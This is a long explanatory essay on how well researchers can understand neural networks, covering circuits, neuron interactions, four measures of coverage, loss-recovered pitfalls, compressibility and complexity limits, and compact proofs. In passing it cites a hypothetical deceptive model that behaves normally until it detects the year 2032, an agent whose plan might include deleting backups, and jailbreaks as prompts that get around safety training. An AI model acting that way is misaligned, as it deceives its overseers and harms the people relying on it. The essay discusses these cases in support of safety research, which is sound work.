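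Researchers understood the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 well enough to write the circuit's weights by hand. This is a much stronger result than explaining how the network handled one photograph, because the rewritten circuit has to work on every photograph.

Reading the weights is harder in transformers. A layer in a simple image network takes input only from the layer before it, but every layer of a transformer takes input from all earlier layers through the residual stream. Olah described this as a set of implicit weights that connect neurons in distant layers. A 36-layer network has 35 pairs of neighbouring layers but 630 pairs in total. Attention adds connections between tokens, and these change with the text.

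Researchers can infer a circuit that doesn't exist even from clear labels and real connections. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in an unlikely place so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He thinks they saw ordinary generalisation, and as far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit of that kind. Labels for the dog neurons could not have revealed the mistake, because it was about what happens to the signal after it reaches them.

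### Why single tests can mislead

Interactions between parts also make it hard to measure how much one part matters. Suppose a neuron raises the score for "Austin". One earlier part, A, detects Texas, and another, B, detects a request for a capital. Each adds 1 to the neuron's input when active, and the neuron activates only if the total is above 1.5. The total is 2 when both are active and 1 when only one is, so the neuron needs both. If the threshold were 0.5, either part would be enough.

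| Threshold | Switch off A | Switch off B | Switch off both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Neuron stops | Neuron stops | Neuron stops |
| 0.5 | Neuron still activates | Neuron still activates | Neuron stops |

Testing one part at a time would make A and B each look responsible for the whole effect with the higher threshold, and useless with the lower one. Only testing them together shows how the neuron combines them.

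Factual knowledge in language models often resembles the second case. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. The model recalls the fact by several routes, so it can often still produce the fact when one of them fails. They also found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact about a Texan city might depend on neurons for Texas, for cities and for the American South.

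This answers one worry about distributed facts, that nobody could read them because the neurons involved would have nothing to do with the subject. Still, a researcher could guess from the labels alone that these neurons have something to do with the fact, but not how many must change before the model loses it, or which of them can substitute for the others. Anyone trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model would need to know both.

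### Pairs, triples and larger groups

Testing every combination of neurons soon becomes impossible. The 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit form 32,896 pairs, about 2.8 million groups of three, and about 10⁷⁷ groups when all sizes are counted.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so those neurons form about 420 times as many pairs and 8,500 times as many groups of three. If every combination could matter, the work of explaining a prediction would grow far faster than the model.

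Studying parts only in pairs can also be misleading. Jonas and Kording found very little correlation between most pairs of transistors, as if each transistor worked independently. But when they used that assumption to predict patterns of activity across 64 transistors, the predictions failed badly.

Most possible interactions between neurons in a language model probably matter very little. Qwen3-8B has about 95 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, more than ten times its number of weights. The model doesn't store a separate number for each pair. How strongly one neuron directly affects another depends on how well the first one's output weights line up with the second one's input weights. Each set contains thousands of numbers, and two sets usually line up poorly unless training has made them match. Many pairs are also almost never active on the same text. If this is true of a neuron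 for Colorado and a neuron for knitting patterns, the connection between them makes almost no difference to what the model does.

Arora and colleagues measured how many connections a circuit needs in a simple grammar task, where Llama 3.1 8B has to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". They started from the 1,000 most important neurons, which have about 500,000 possible connections. The strongest 100,000 or so were enough to reproduce more than 80 percent of the model's preference for the right verb. The paper calls this 10 percent of the possible connections, but based on its figures, the share seems closer to 20 percent.

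The great majority of connections added little in this task. But 100,000 connections are still far too many for a person to read, even for a task as simple as choosing between singular and plural. The connections left out may also matter together. If 400,000 connections each supplied a two-millionth of the preference, removing any one would have almost no effect, but together they would supply a fifth of it.

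### Where a circuit ends

Researchers decide where a circuit ends, and so how large it is. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a piece of the network, made up of features and the weights between them. Arora and colleagues define it as a small part of the model's computation that underlies the model's behaviour on a particular task or dataset. They allow the circuit's neurons and connections to differ between inputs, and they count the same neuron separately on each token. This makes their circuit closer to a piece of what the network does with certain texts.

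The researchers judge a circuit by two measures, faithfulness and completeness. Suppose that after "The parents", the model scores "are" 4 points higher than "is", and that this gap falls to 0 when every neuron is set to its average activation. To measure faithfulness, the researchers let the circuit work normally and set all the other neurons to their averages. If the gap is then 3.6, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9. To measure completeness, they do the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If the gap is then 0.2, completeness is 0.2 / 4, or 0.05. Despite the name, a low completeness score is better, because it means that little of the behaviour comes from outside the circuit.

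In the grammar task, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. But the averages come from similar sentences, so the neurons outside the circuit may still supply whatever those sentences have in common. The 200 neurons explain how the model chooses between "is" and "are", but not how it predicts that a verb should come next.

The size of a circuit also depends on other choices researchers make. Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times as large when they built them from the numbers that MLP blocks add to the stream instead of from the neurons inside those blocks. A better method of ranking neurons made the circuits smaller. For the Dallas question, they counted neurons that supplied at least 0.5 percent of the combined score of the model's top five answers, and excluded 12 neurons by hand. A lower threshold would have produced a larger circuit from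 the same model and prompt.

Méloux and colleagues ask a more basic question, whether the evidence supports only one explanation. If several circuits fit the same observations equally well, a researcher who has found one of them hasn't shown that the model uses it. They recommend treating a circuit like a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. Such tests would also help researchers compare models, since a difference in circuit size might otherwise reflect only which circuits they happened to find.

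### Whether circuits grow with the model

Very few studies have measured how circuit size changes with model size. The most direct evidence comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, who compared models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights on simple language tasks. Larger models tended to have larger circuits for the same task. A circuit's size could also change considerably during training while the model kept using the same algorithm.

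Similar algorithms also appeared in models of different sizes. A bigger circuit may therefore take little extra effort to understand if it does the same thing with more components. But these circuits consisted of attention units and whole MLP blocks, so the study doesn't show how the number of neurons or the connections between them change as models grow. Its largest model is also very small by today's standards.

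Arora and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, but their aim was to compare neurons with sparse autoencoders. The rising number of neurons that inneratom-ai found does not measure circuit size either, because it includes all the neurons a model needs to predict a token, not just those it needs for one task.

A useful study would compare models in two ways. Giving every model the same easy task would show whether larger models do familiar things in more complicated ways. Giving each model the hardest task it can do reliably would show how complicated its most advanced abilities are. A large model might complete "The parents" with a smaller circuit than a small model uses, yet still need a very large one to find a flaw in a mathematical proof. The second comparison probably matters more for safety, and nobody seems to have made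 it.

The second half of premise 2 is therefore true of possible interactions, because their number must grow if more neurons are active. There is little evidence on whether it is also true of the interactions that matter, and that evidence comes from small models doing easy tasks.

### Networks with fewer connections

Developers can train a model to have fewer connections than ordinary training produces. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. At that rate, a neuron that could take input from 2,000 numbers in the residual stream would use about two of them, so a researcher could examine both.

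One task was to close quoted text in a program with the correct quotation mark, single or double. The model's full method has two steps. First, an early layer produces one signal for any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single marks from double ones. Then an attention unit in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, so the model predicts the matching mark.

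Across the tasks tested, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. If the number of possible pairs of parts scales with the square of the number of parts, a circuit 16 times smaller has about 256 times fewer pairs to check.

Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. For a given size, making the weights sparser also made a model less capable. But larger sparse models had smaller circuits for the same capability, so in this respect scale made the models easier to understand as well as more capable.

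This improvement has not yet reached large models. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and Qwen3-32B has about a thousand times as many weights. They also have early results from using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, which would avoid replacing today's models with versions that need much more compute. So far, their work shows that connections are tangled partly because of how developers train networks, and that scaling up a network doesn't have to make every circuit larger.

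### Working outwards from what is known

Olah proposes starting with tiny portions of an ordinary network, understanding them rigorously, and gradually extending them. For example, once researchers understand the neurons that detect curves, they can use that knowledge to explain how later layers combine curves into circles and boundaries. He expects this to be very hard, but he objects to treating the problem as either trivial or impossible, and points out that biologists kept studying cells even though cells are complicated.

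With this approach, researchers don't have to understand everything at once, and their understanding of each portion can be useful before they finish the rest. Its weakness is that each portion also depends on parts outside it. Suppose a network has 1,000 parts and any two of them might interact. A portion of 100 parts has 4,950 possible interactions within it and 90,000 with the rest of the network. The internal interactions outnumber the external ones only when the portion includes more than about two-thirds of the network.

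Real networks should be easier than this, because most of the possible interactions will be weak. If the network has natural divisions, researchers can also choose a portion with few connections to its surroundings, like the section of the chip that adds numbers. Weight-sparse training could also help, because it leaves fewer connections that could cross a boundary.

Part of a network can look self-contained only because researchers haven't seen the input that makes another part interfere with it. Olah worried in 2023 that unanticipated behaviour could suddenly appear as long as superposition remained unsolved. If Cammarata is right that superposition was a misdiagnosis, that source of surprises may be much smaller than Olah feared. Researchers would still have to check the connections between that part and the rest of the network, including those that have no effect on ordinary text.

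## How much of a model is understood

Researchers who work outwards from a few known circuits will want to know how much of the model they have covered, but in October 2026 two researchers gave figures that seem to contradict each other. Cammarata estimated from an audit that about 90 percent of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict AI behaviour from models' internals, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the dispute, Hilton also thought that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

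### What the critics objected to

*Media Monitor* gives Hilton's figure without a method or a unit, so it could refer to neurons, connections, behaviours or a general impression. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could say exactly what each number in the program meant and predict what changing it would do. By that standard, knowing that a neuron has something to do with Texas counts for very little. Yudkowsky and Soares write that interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of the engineers' level of understanding. This is similar to Hilton's figure, but they say that they guessed it rather than calculated it.

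ARC's research suggests that Hilton may also have a demanding standard. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how Winer and his colleagues hope to detect structure as it forms during a model's training, use that structure to estimate how often the finished model would fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower the estimate. The estimate would have to be good even if nobody has seen the model fail. If Hilton counts only understanding that could support such an estimate, a tiny figure makes sense, because a list of neuron labels can't support one.

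Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. He is not opposed to interpretability, and in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) he called the field's pace of innovation incredible and noted that its researchers are used to scepticism and dismissal. Tigges and colleagues published their tests of neuron descriptions three weeks later, which weakens his criticism that the essay is little more than a hunch. But those tests are mostly about single neurons, so his point about the underlying problems still stands.

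Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. By then his team had already moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. For someone with that goal, making neurons easier to interpret matters only if it helps solve those problems.

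Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far. He told MIT Technology Review that the good news is not a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### From percentages to neurons

Qwen3-32B's published configuration lists 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or 1,638,400 in total. Each neuron has two poles, so the model has 3,276,800 poles.

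| Cammarata's estimate | Share of poles | Number of poles |
|---|---|---|
| One main job | about 90% | about 2,950,000 |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | about 229,000 |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% | about 66,000 to 131,000 |

A person working 2,000 hours a year would need between five and eleven years to spend ten minutes on each pole in the last row. AI agents could work much faster. But the percentages don't show whether these are poles the model hardly uses or ones that contribute to the behaviour people most want to explain.

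Researchers may not have studied the other three million or so either. Cammarata's figure is an estimate of how many poles would make sense to someone who looked at them. A librarian who takes 100 books from the shelves and finds that 90 are in English can conclude that she could read about 90 percent of the library, but she hasn't read it. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

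Both figures could be true of the same model. Neurons in different layers of Qwen3-32B form about 1.3 trillion pairs. Someone who had labelled every neuron and checked 100 million of those pairs would have covered 100 percent of the neurons and 0.008 percent of the pairs. The second percentage greatly understates what that person would know, because most pairs barely matter, but the example shows how much a figure can depend on what is counted.

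Cammarata and Hilton were also writing about different models. Cammarata studied open models, including very large ones. Hilton's figure is for top models, and the leading companies keep theirs private. testingthewaters thinks at least some of Goodfire's findings will carry over to those private models, but points out that nobody outside the companies can check.

### Four measures of coverage

Coverage is the share of a model that existing explanations account for, and there are at least four reasonable ways to measure it.

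| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Parts labelled | Parts with a tested description, divided by all parts |
| Performance kept | The model's performance after researchers replace some or all of it with their explanation, compared with its performance before |
| Prompts traced | Prompts whose computation researchers have traced and checked, divided by all prompts in a representative sample |
| Behaviour predicted | Correct predictions that people made before seeing the output, divided by all their predictions |

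The share of a model's parts that are labelled doesn't measure how well people understand the way those parts work together. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a 2024 example from the research lab Transluce. Language models at the time often answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce already had AI-written descriptions of what activates the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its researchers found that some of the neurons that were strongly active when the model made this mistake had descriptions about the September 11 attacks, dates in general or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly.

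The labels were essential to this discovery, but Transluce had the same share of parts labelled before and after it. The researchers learned which parts were interfering with a particular answer.

The share of prompts traced depends heavily on which prompts are counted. Lindsey and colleagues succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they chose those prompts themselves, and users send many that are longer and messier. If researchers traced 10,000 of the billion prompts sent to a model, they would have traced 0.001 percent. That figure may understate how much is understood, because one well-tested explanation of how a model finds state capitals could cover thousands of similar questions, or overstate it, because a prompt can count as traced even when the graph leaves out much of the computation.

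Predicting a model's behaviour comes closest to understanding the whole model, but people can often do it without looking inside. Because of this, testingthewaters suggests asking whether an explanation predicts the behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does. Hilton's proposed formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the matching sampling principle, uses a different baseline. Roughly, it requires an estimate made from the model's internals to be at least as accurate as one made by running the model on random inputs with the same amount of computing.

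A high share of correct predictions can also hide rare failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Suppose one in a billion of today's prompts would make the model think it is 2032. Someone who always predicted normal behaviour would be right 99.9999999 percent of the time. A test of a million random prompts would have only a one in a thousand chance of including a failure, even though failures would be widespread in 2032. Hilton thinks methods that examine the model's internals are more promising for such cases, but his team's language-model experiments used transformers with only one to four layers.

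### Why the share of performance kept can flatter

When researchers replace part of a model with their explanation of it, the loss usually rises. They often report the result as "loss recovered":

loss recovered = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the original model's loss, L₁ is the loss with the explanation in place, and L₀ is the loss after researchers set the same activations to zero. If L is 2, L₁ is 3 and L₀ is 13, the explanation recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91 percent.

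This sounds excellent mainly because 13 is a very high loss. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Setting all the activations at one point in the residual stream to zero can make a model worse than random guessing, so almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed a more revealing comparison, based on how much computing power it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss. He estimated this with the Chinchilla scaling curves, which describe how loss falls as training compute increases. Each further reduction takes much more compute than the last, so a small rise in a good model's loss can be equivalent to losing most of its training compute.

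A rounded version of such a curve, for a model with a loss of 2, is

loss = 1.7 + 0.3 × C^(−0.15)

where C is the fraction of the original model's training compute. With 13 as the loss after setting activations to zero, it gives:

| Training compute | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.00 | 100% |
| A half | 2.03 | 99.7% |
| A tenth | 2.12 | 98.9% |
| A hundredth | 2.30 | 97.3% |
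| About an 18,000th | 3.00 | 91% |

An explanation could recover almost 99 percent of the loss and still predict text no better than a model with a tenth of the training.

Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting a leading sparse autoencoder into a language model usually reduced its performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the compute. The best result he knew of was about a tenth, for OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder. These figures were for one autoencoder at one layer. To study a circuit that runs through several layers, researchers would have to insert several autoencoders, which could reduce performance further.

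Leo Gao, who worked on the GPT-4 dictionary, broadly agreed and said that comparing against zeroed activations gives misleadingly big numbers. Nanda agreed that people easily overlook the problem. But he guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful even if they greatly reduce effective compute, and pointed out that the right scaling curve for a model is hard to find.

A newer result looks better on this measure, though it tests something easier. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest activations and measured a 2.9 percent rise in loss. On the rounded curve, that rise is like training with about a third of the compute. This comparison is rough because the curve describes other models and other text, but it suggests that a 2.9 percent rise in loss may not be a small drop in ability.

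This test also left the remaining neurons running as usual, so it didn't replace anything with an explanation. Tigges and colleagues came closer by substituting activations predicted from written descriptions, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching off a neuron. If someone replaced every neuron this way at once, the errors might cancel out or build up from layer to layer.

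Performance can stay perfect when nobody has explained anything. Bushnaq noted that using the network's own neurons gives a perfect reconstruction. A high score is therefore impressive only if the explanation is also simpler than the model or easier to understand. Gao suggested measuring this separately, by asking whether people can explain when each dictionary entry activates.

Because loss is an average, an explanation can also score well while missing one of the model's abilities. Suppose a model uses its knowledge of a dangerous chemical on one token in 10,000, and the explanation leaves that knowledge out. If the loss on those tokens rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005, so the score would barely change even if that knowledge was what a safety researcher was looking for.

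Bushnaq argued, without measuring it, that this kind of problem would get worse as models grow. He thought that destroying 95 percent of GPT-2's circuits might make its predictions look quite different, but that GPT-4 might still get most common predictions roughly right with only 5 percent of its circuits left. The same small change in predictions could then mean that an explanation has missed far more of the larger model. If he is right, researchers could report the same score for every new model while their explanations covered less and less of what the models can do.

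### Coverage depends on the text

All four measures can change when researchers use different text, even if the model and the explanation stay the same. For example, an explanation might correctly predict 99 percent of a model's responses to ordinary prompts but only 40 percent of its responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

| Jailbreaks in the test | Responses predicted correctly |
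|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 93.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 69.5% |

A company could honestly report any of these numbers. The first might best describe everyday use, but someone trying to misuse the model could send only jailbreaks.

The label on a single neuron can also change with the dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 (cited by Shone and Dunlap). This was one reason researchers moved away from neurons. For example, a neuron that responds to American states in encyclopedia articles might respond to delivery addresses in online orders. Each label would work well on the text it came from, so a researcher with only one of the collections would have no reason to doubt it.

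testingthewaters argues that the choice matters especially for safety, because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet. An explanation that works only on familiar documents doesn't do that. Besides jailbreaks and gibberish, testingthewaters would like to see results for "glitch tokens" such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that made some older models behave strangely. Another suggestion is to test the documents that developers use to shape a model's character, since later training may give these unusual weight.

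Another test would be to invent a small world with random rules, show the model a list of recent observations from it, and ask the model for the next one. The model couldn't have memorised the answer, so an explanation of the model would have to predict how it works out an unfamiliar pattern.

Researchers could report a separate score for each kind of text, so that good results on ordinary documents wouldn't hide poor ones elsewhere. They would still have no score for kinds of text that nobody thought to test.

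## Whether a large model has a short, faithful description

According to premise 3, no short account of a large model is faithful enough to let someone skip most of its parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a well-known case for this view in AI Frontiers. He argues that today's models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components influence one another through weak connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather, another complex system, by following every molecule, and people can't explain many of their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the one beside it. A model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks doubts that anyone could distil its behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, he says, we might not have needed such a complex model.

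Limiting the description to a paragraph is very strict, because a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth of the size of a one-terabyte model. A one-gigabyte description would be a thousand times shorter than the model and still fill about half a million pages.

The point about not needing the model also conflates a description of everything a model contains with a description of how it works. Nobody can shorten a phone book much, but "names in alphabetical order, each with a number" explains how it works. Winer draws on a similar distinction from theoretical computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which for a random string is about as long as the string itself. Its sophistication is roughly the length of a description of its structure alone, and for a random string "it's random" is enough. Much of a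 language model may be like the phone book, with many incompressible facts that the model looks up in a few standard ways. A short account of those ways would not let anyone build a smaller model that contained the same facts.

Hendrycks is more convincing about edge cases. Compression keeps common patterns and drops exceptions, and he points out that the risks are often in the exceptions.

He does think people can study models at a higher level. He recommends representation engineering, which measures and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, and says researchers have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. He also notes that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that single components matter less than how they are organised. His argument is mainly against building an account up from neurons, so a shorter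 account at a higher level may still be possible, although it could miss exceptions too.

### Systems with no shortcut

Computational irreducibility, an idea Stephen Wolfram set out in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), raises a more general doubt. For some systems, the quickest way to find out what they will do is to run them.

His best-known examples are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update at once. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated. If a cell and its right neighbour were both 0, the cell takes the value its left neighbour had. Otherwise, it takes the opposite value.

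Rule 90 has a shortcut. After two steps, a cell's value depends only on the starting values of the two cells two places away, because the influence of the cells in between cancels out. After 1,024 steps, it depends only on the starting values of the two cells 1,024 places away, so one comparison replaces about a million updates. Wolfram found no such shortcut for Rule 30. Every part is clear in both systems, so understanding the parts isn't enough to determine whether a shortcut exists.

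Even an irreducible system can sometimes be predicted in outline. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, grouped cells into blocks and found simpler rules for the blocks. This worked even for a system that can carry out any computation, as long as they gave up some fine detail.

For language models, irreducibility matters less when someone only wants to predict one answer, since they can run the model. It also limits predictions of the result more than descriptions of how the model reaches it. If a user asks a model to work through 1,000 steps of Rule 30, no short account of the model is likely to give the final row, but one might correctly describe the model as following the rule. Cases where safety depends on the result are harder. An AI agent might spend hours working out a plan, and a researcher who understood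 how it plans might still have no quick way to tell whether the plan will include deleting the backups.

### Modules that interact weakly

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, gave a reason for optimism in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within modules and only weakly between them. One of his examples was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room.

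Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. The cubicles in room A are at 30 and 20 degrees, and both cubicles in room B are at 10. Each minute, every cubicle's temperature moves 40 percent of the way toward that of the other cubicle in its room. One cubicle in each room also touches the wall between the rooms, and the temperatures of these two each move only 2 percent of the way toward the other.

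Someone could replace the four temperatures with two room averages, which start 15 degrees apart, and the rule that the gap between them shrinks by 2 percent a minute. If the wall were as thin as the partitions, the same reasoning would give a rate of 40 percent a minute.

| Heat through the wall | Time | Gap according to the rule | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 60 minutes | 4.5 degrees | 4.6 degrees |
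| 40 percent | 5 minutes | 1.2 degrees | 3.8 degrees |

If the walls between rooms are thick, each room settles to a single temperature long before much heat crosses them, so the average temperature of each room is nearly all anyone needs. A building with 100 rooms of 100 cubicles could then be described with 100 averages instead of 10,000 temperatures. This short description fails if the walls are thin, because heat crosses before the rooms have settled.

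If a language model had modules like these, researchers could understand each separately and then study a much smaller number of connections between them. But Simon's walls never change thickness, whereas an unusual prompt might make two normally separate parts of a network interact strongly.

### Averaging away the detail

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to borrow a more general method from physics, renormalisation. Physicists use it to describe a system at coarser and coarser resolutions. At each step they average out the finest details (coarse-graining), then adjust the remaining description so that it still predicts large-scale measurements correctly.

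For example, averaging neighbouring pairs in the sequence 5, 3, 5, 3, 9, 7, 9, 7 gives 4, 4, 8, 8, and averaging again gives 4, 8. The first step removes the alternation between neighbours, but the jump between the two halves remains after both. Physicists call a detail irrelevant if its influence shrinks as the description gets coarser, and relevant if its influence grows.

Greenspan and colleagues would like interpretability tools to do the same with a network's features. A tool would choose a resolution, identify the features that matter at that resolution, and set a limit on how much the discarded details could change the result. The limit matters most, because with it people would know when they can trust the short description.

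Networks show some signs of organising information by scale. Language models track things that change slowly over a text, such as topic and tone, alongside grammar and exact words. Image generators that work by removing noise settle the overall composition before the textures. Greenspan and colleagues also point out that activations hardly vary along many directions, which suggests that the network treats those directions as noise for the task.

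This is fairly weak evidence for a short description that covers every case. A direction that hardly varies on ordinary text might vary a lot on a jailbreak. Small details can also have large effects, as the word "not" does in a contract. Physicists usually know what "coarser" means because they can measure distance, but nobody has established the right scale for a neural network. Greenspan and colleagues warn that a poor choice of scale could produce a cryptic description. They present their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense.

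ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks that ARC trained on simple tasks, allows a more direct look at the weights. One network has 16 neurons and 432 weights. Five of its neurons form a nearly isolated group that the researchers could understand by itself, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. So training can produce separable modules, though in this network less than a third of the neurons belong to one.

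Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to focus on breaking models into components, has also become more interested in higher-level descriptions. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's newer directions include describing what he calls model cognition "at different levels of abstraction".

### How hard explanations are to find

A short description could exist and still be too hard to find. Complexity theorists call a problem intractable if, under standard assumptions, no method can solve every case without the work growing extremely quickly with the problem's size.

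Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this theory to explanations of single outputs. One kind of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. Suppose a bank gives an applicant 4 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for having a phone, and approves anyone with at least 6. For an approved applicant who has all four, "steady job and savings" is a sufficient reason, because those two give 7 points. No sufficient reason is smaller, because no single item gives 6.

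For a linear model like this one, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find by adding items, largest contribution first, until the rest can't change the result. A neural network may combine its inputs in any way. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, an exhaustive search would have to consider about a billion sets and, for each set, up to a billion ways to fill in the other inputs. Barceló and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no method can solve this problem efficiently for every network. They also proved that it is intractable for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to interpret.

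*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares explaining one output with explaining the whole model. In the global version, the task is to find the smallest set of input features that determines the output in every case.

| Model | Smallest reason for one output | Smallest set for all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Tractable | Intractable |
| Decision tree | Intractable | Tractable |
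| Neural network | Intractable | Intractable, but less so |

The global problem can be easier because it has only one answer, the set of all inputs that ever make a difference, and a researcher can find it by checking the inputs one at a time. A single output, by contrast, may have many sufficient reasons of different sizes.

This doesn't mean that understanding a whole network is easier than understanding one answer, because the global explanation is only a list of inputs that sometimes matter. In a language model, nearly every word of a prompt can matter, so the list would explain almost nothing.

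*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour is intractable, and that many related problems stay intractable even if researchers accept an approximate answer. The paper also shows that it is easier to find a circuit with at least one essential part. If a researcher switches off neurons in a fixed order until the network's answer to one prompt changes, the last neuron switched off is essential to the circuit that remained just before. The researcher can find such a neuron among a million with about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range to search. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary parts.

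These are all worst-case results. They show that no method works quickly on every possible network, including networks designed to encode a difficult puzzle. Trained networks might be much easier. Training is a good precedent. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that finding the right weights is intractable in the worst case even for a network with three neurons, yet developers now train networks with trillions of weights.

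However, we can't assume that trained networks are easy to explain. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a model's weights, studying the finished weights would be hopeless, even if a short description of the original existed. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would scramble a network this way, but the possibility is one reason ARC wants to follow structure as it forms during training.

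### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

People who disagree about whether a description is short and faithful need a way to measure both. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use what they know about a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the bound close to the model's real accuracy.

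The paper's main example is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP blocks. It reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences, so a computer can prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. That proof requires no understanding of how the model works, and it is very long.

A shorter proof has to use the model's method, which is to attend more to larger numbers and copy what it attends to. In an idealised version, the attention unit weights each number in proportion to *e* raised to that number. Given 3, 9, 5 and 7, it gives 9 about 87 percent of its attention, 7 about 12 percent, and the other two less than 2 percent together. It adds these weights to the scores of the matching answers, so the model outputs 9.

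If a sequence doesn't contain the number one below its largest, then at worst the other three numbers are all two below the largest. Each then gets *e*⁻², or 0.135, times as much attention as the largest. Together they get only 0.41 times as much, so the model must output the largest number. This argument covers 63⁴ + 1 sequences, which proves an accuracy of at least 93.9 percent without running the model.

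The idealised model's real accuracy is higher. It fails only when the other three numbers are all one below the largest, which happens in 252 sequences. Each of the three then gets about 0.37 times as much attention as the largest, so together they get about 1.10 times as much. A slightly longer proof could give the exact accuracy by counting the copies of the number one below the largest.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies for the real model and tried them on versions trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of how the model works, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. This supports using proof length and bound tightness together as a measure of understanding, since a vague explanation wouldn't help much with a proof even if it sounded convincing.

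The obstacle was noise in the real model's weights, which follow the simple method only approximately. The researchers found no pattern in the small errors left over, and these errors compound when the model multiplies several tables of weights together. A short proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, because checking them individually would make it long again.

For example, suppose 100 leftover errors could each change the gap between two answers by 0.01 in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model will almost never make a mistake, but a proof that allows for the worst case can't rule one out. Models with more layers have more places for such errors to build up.

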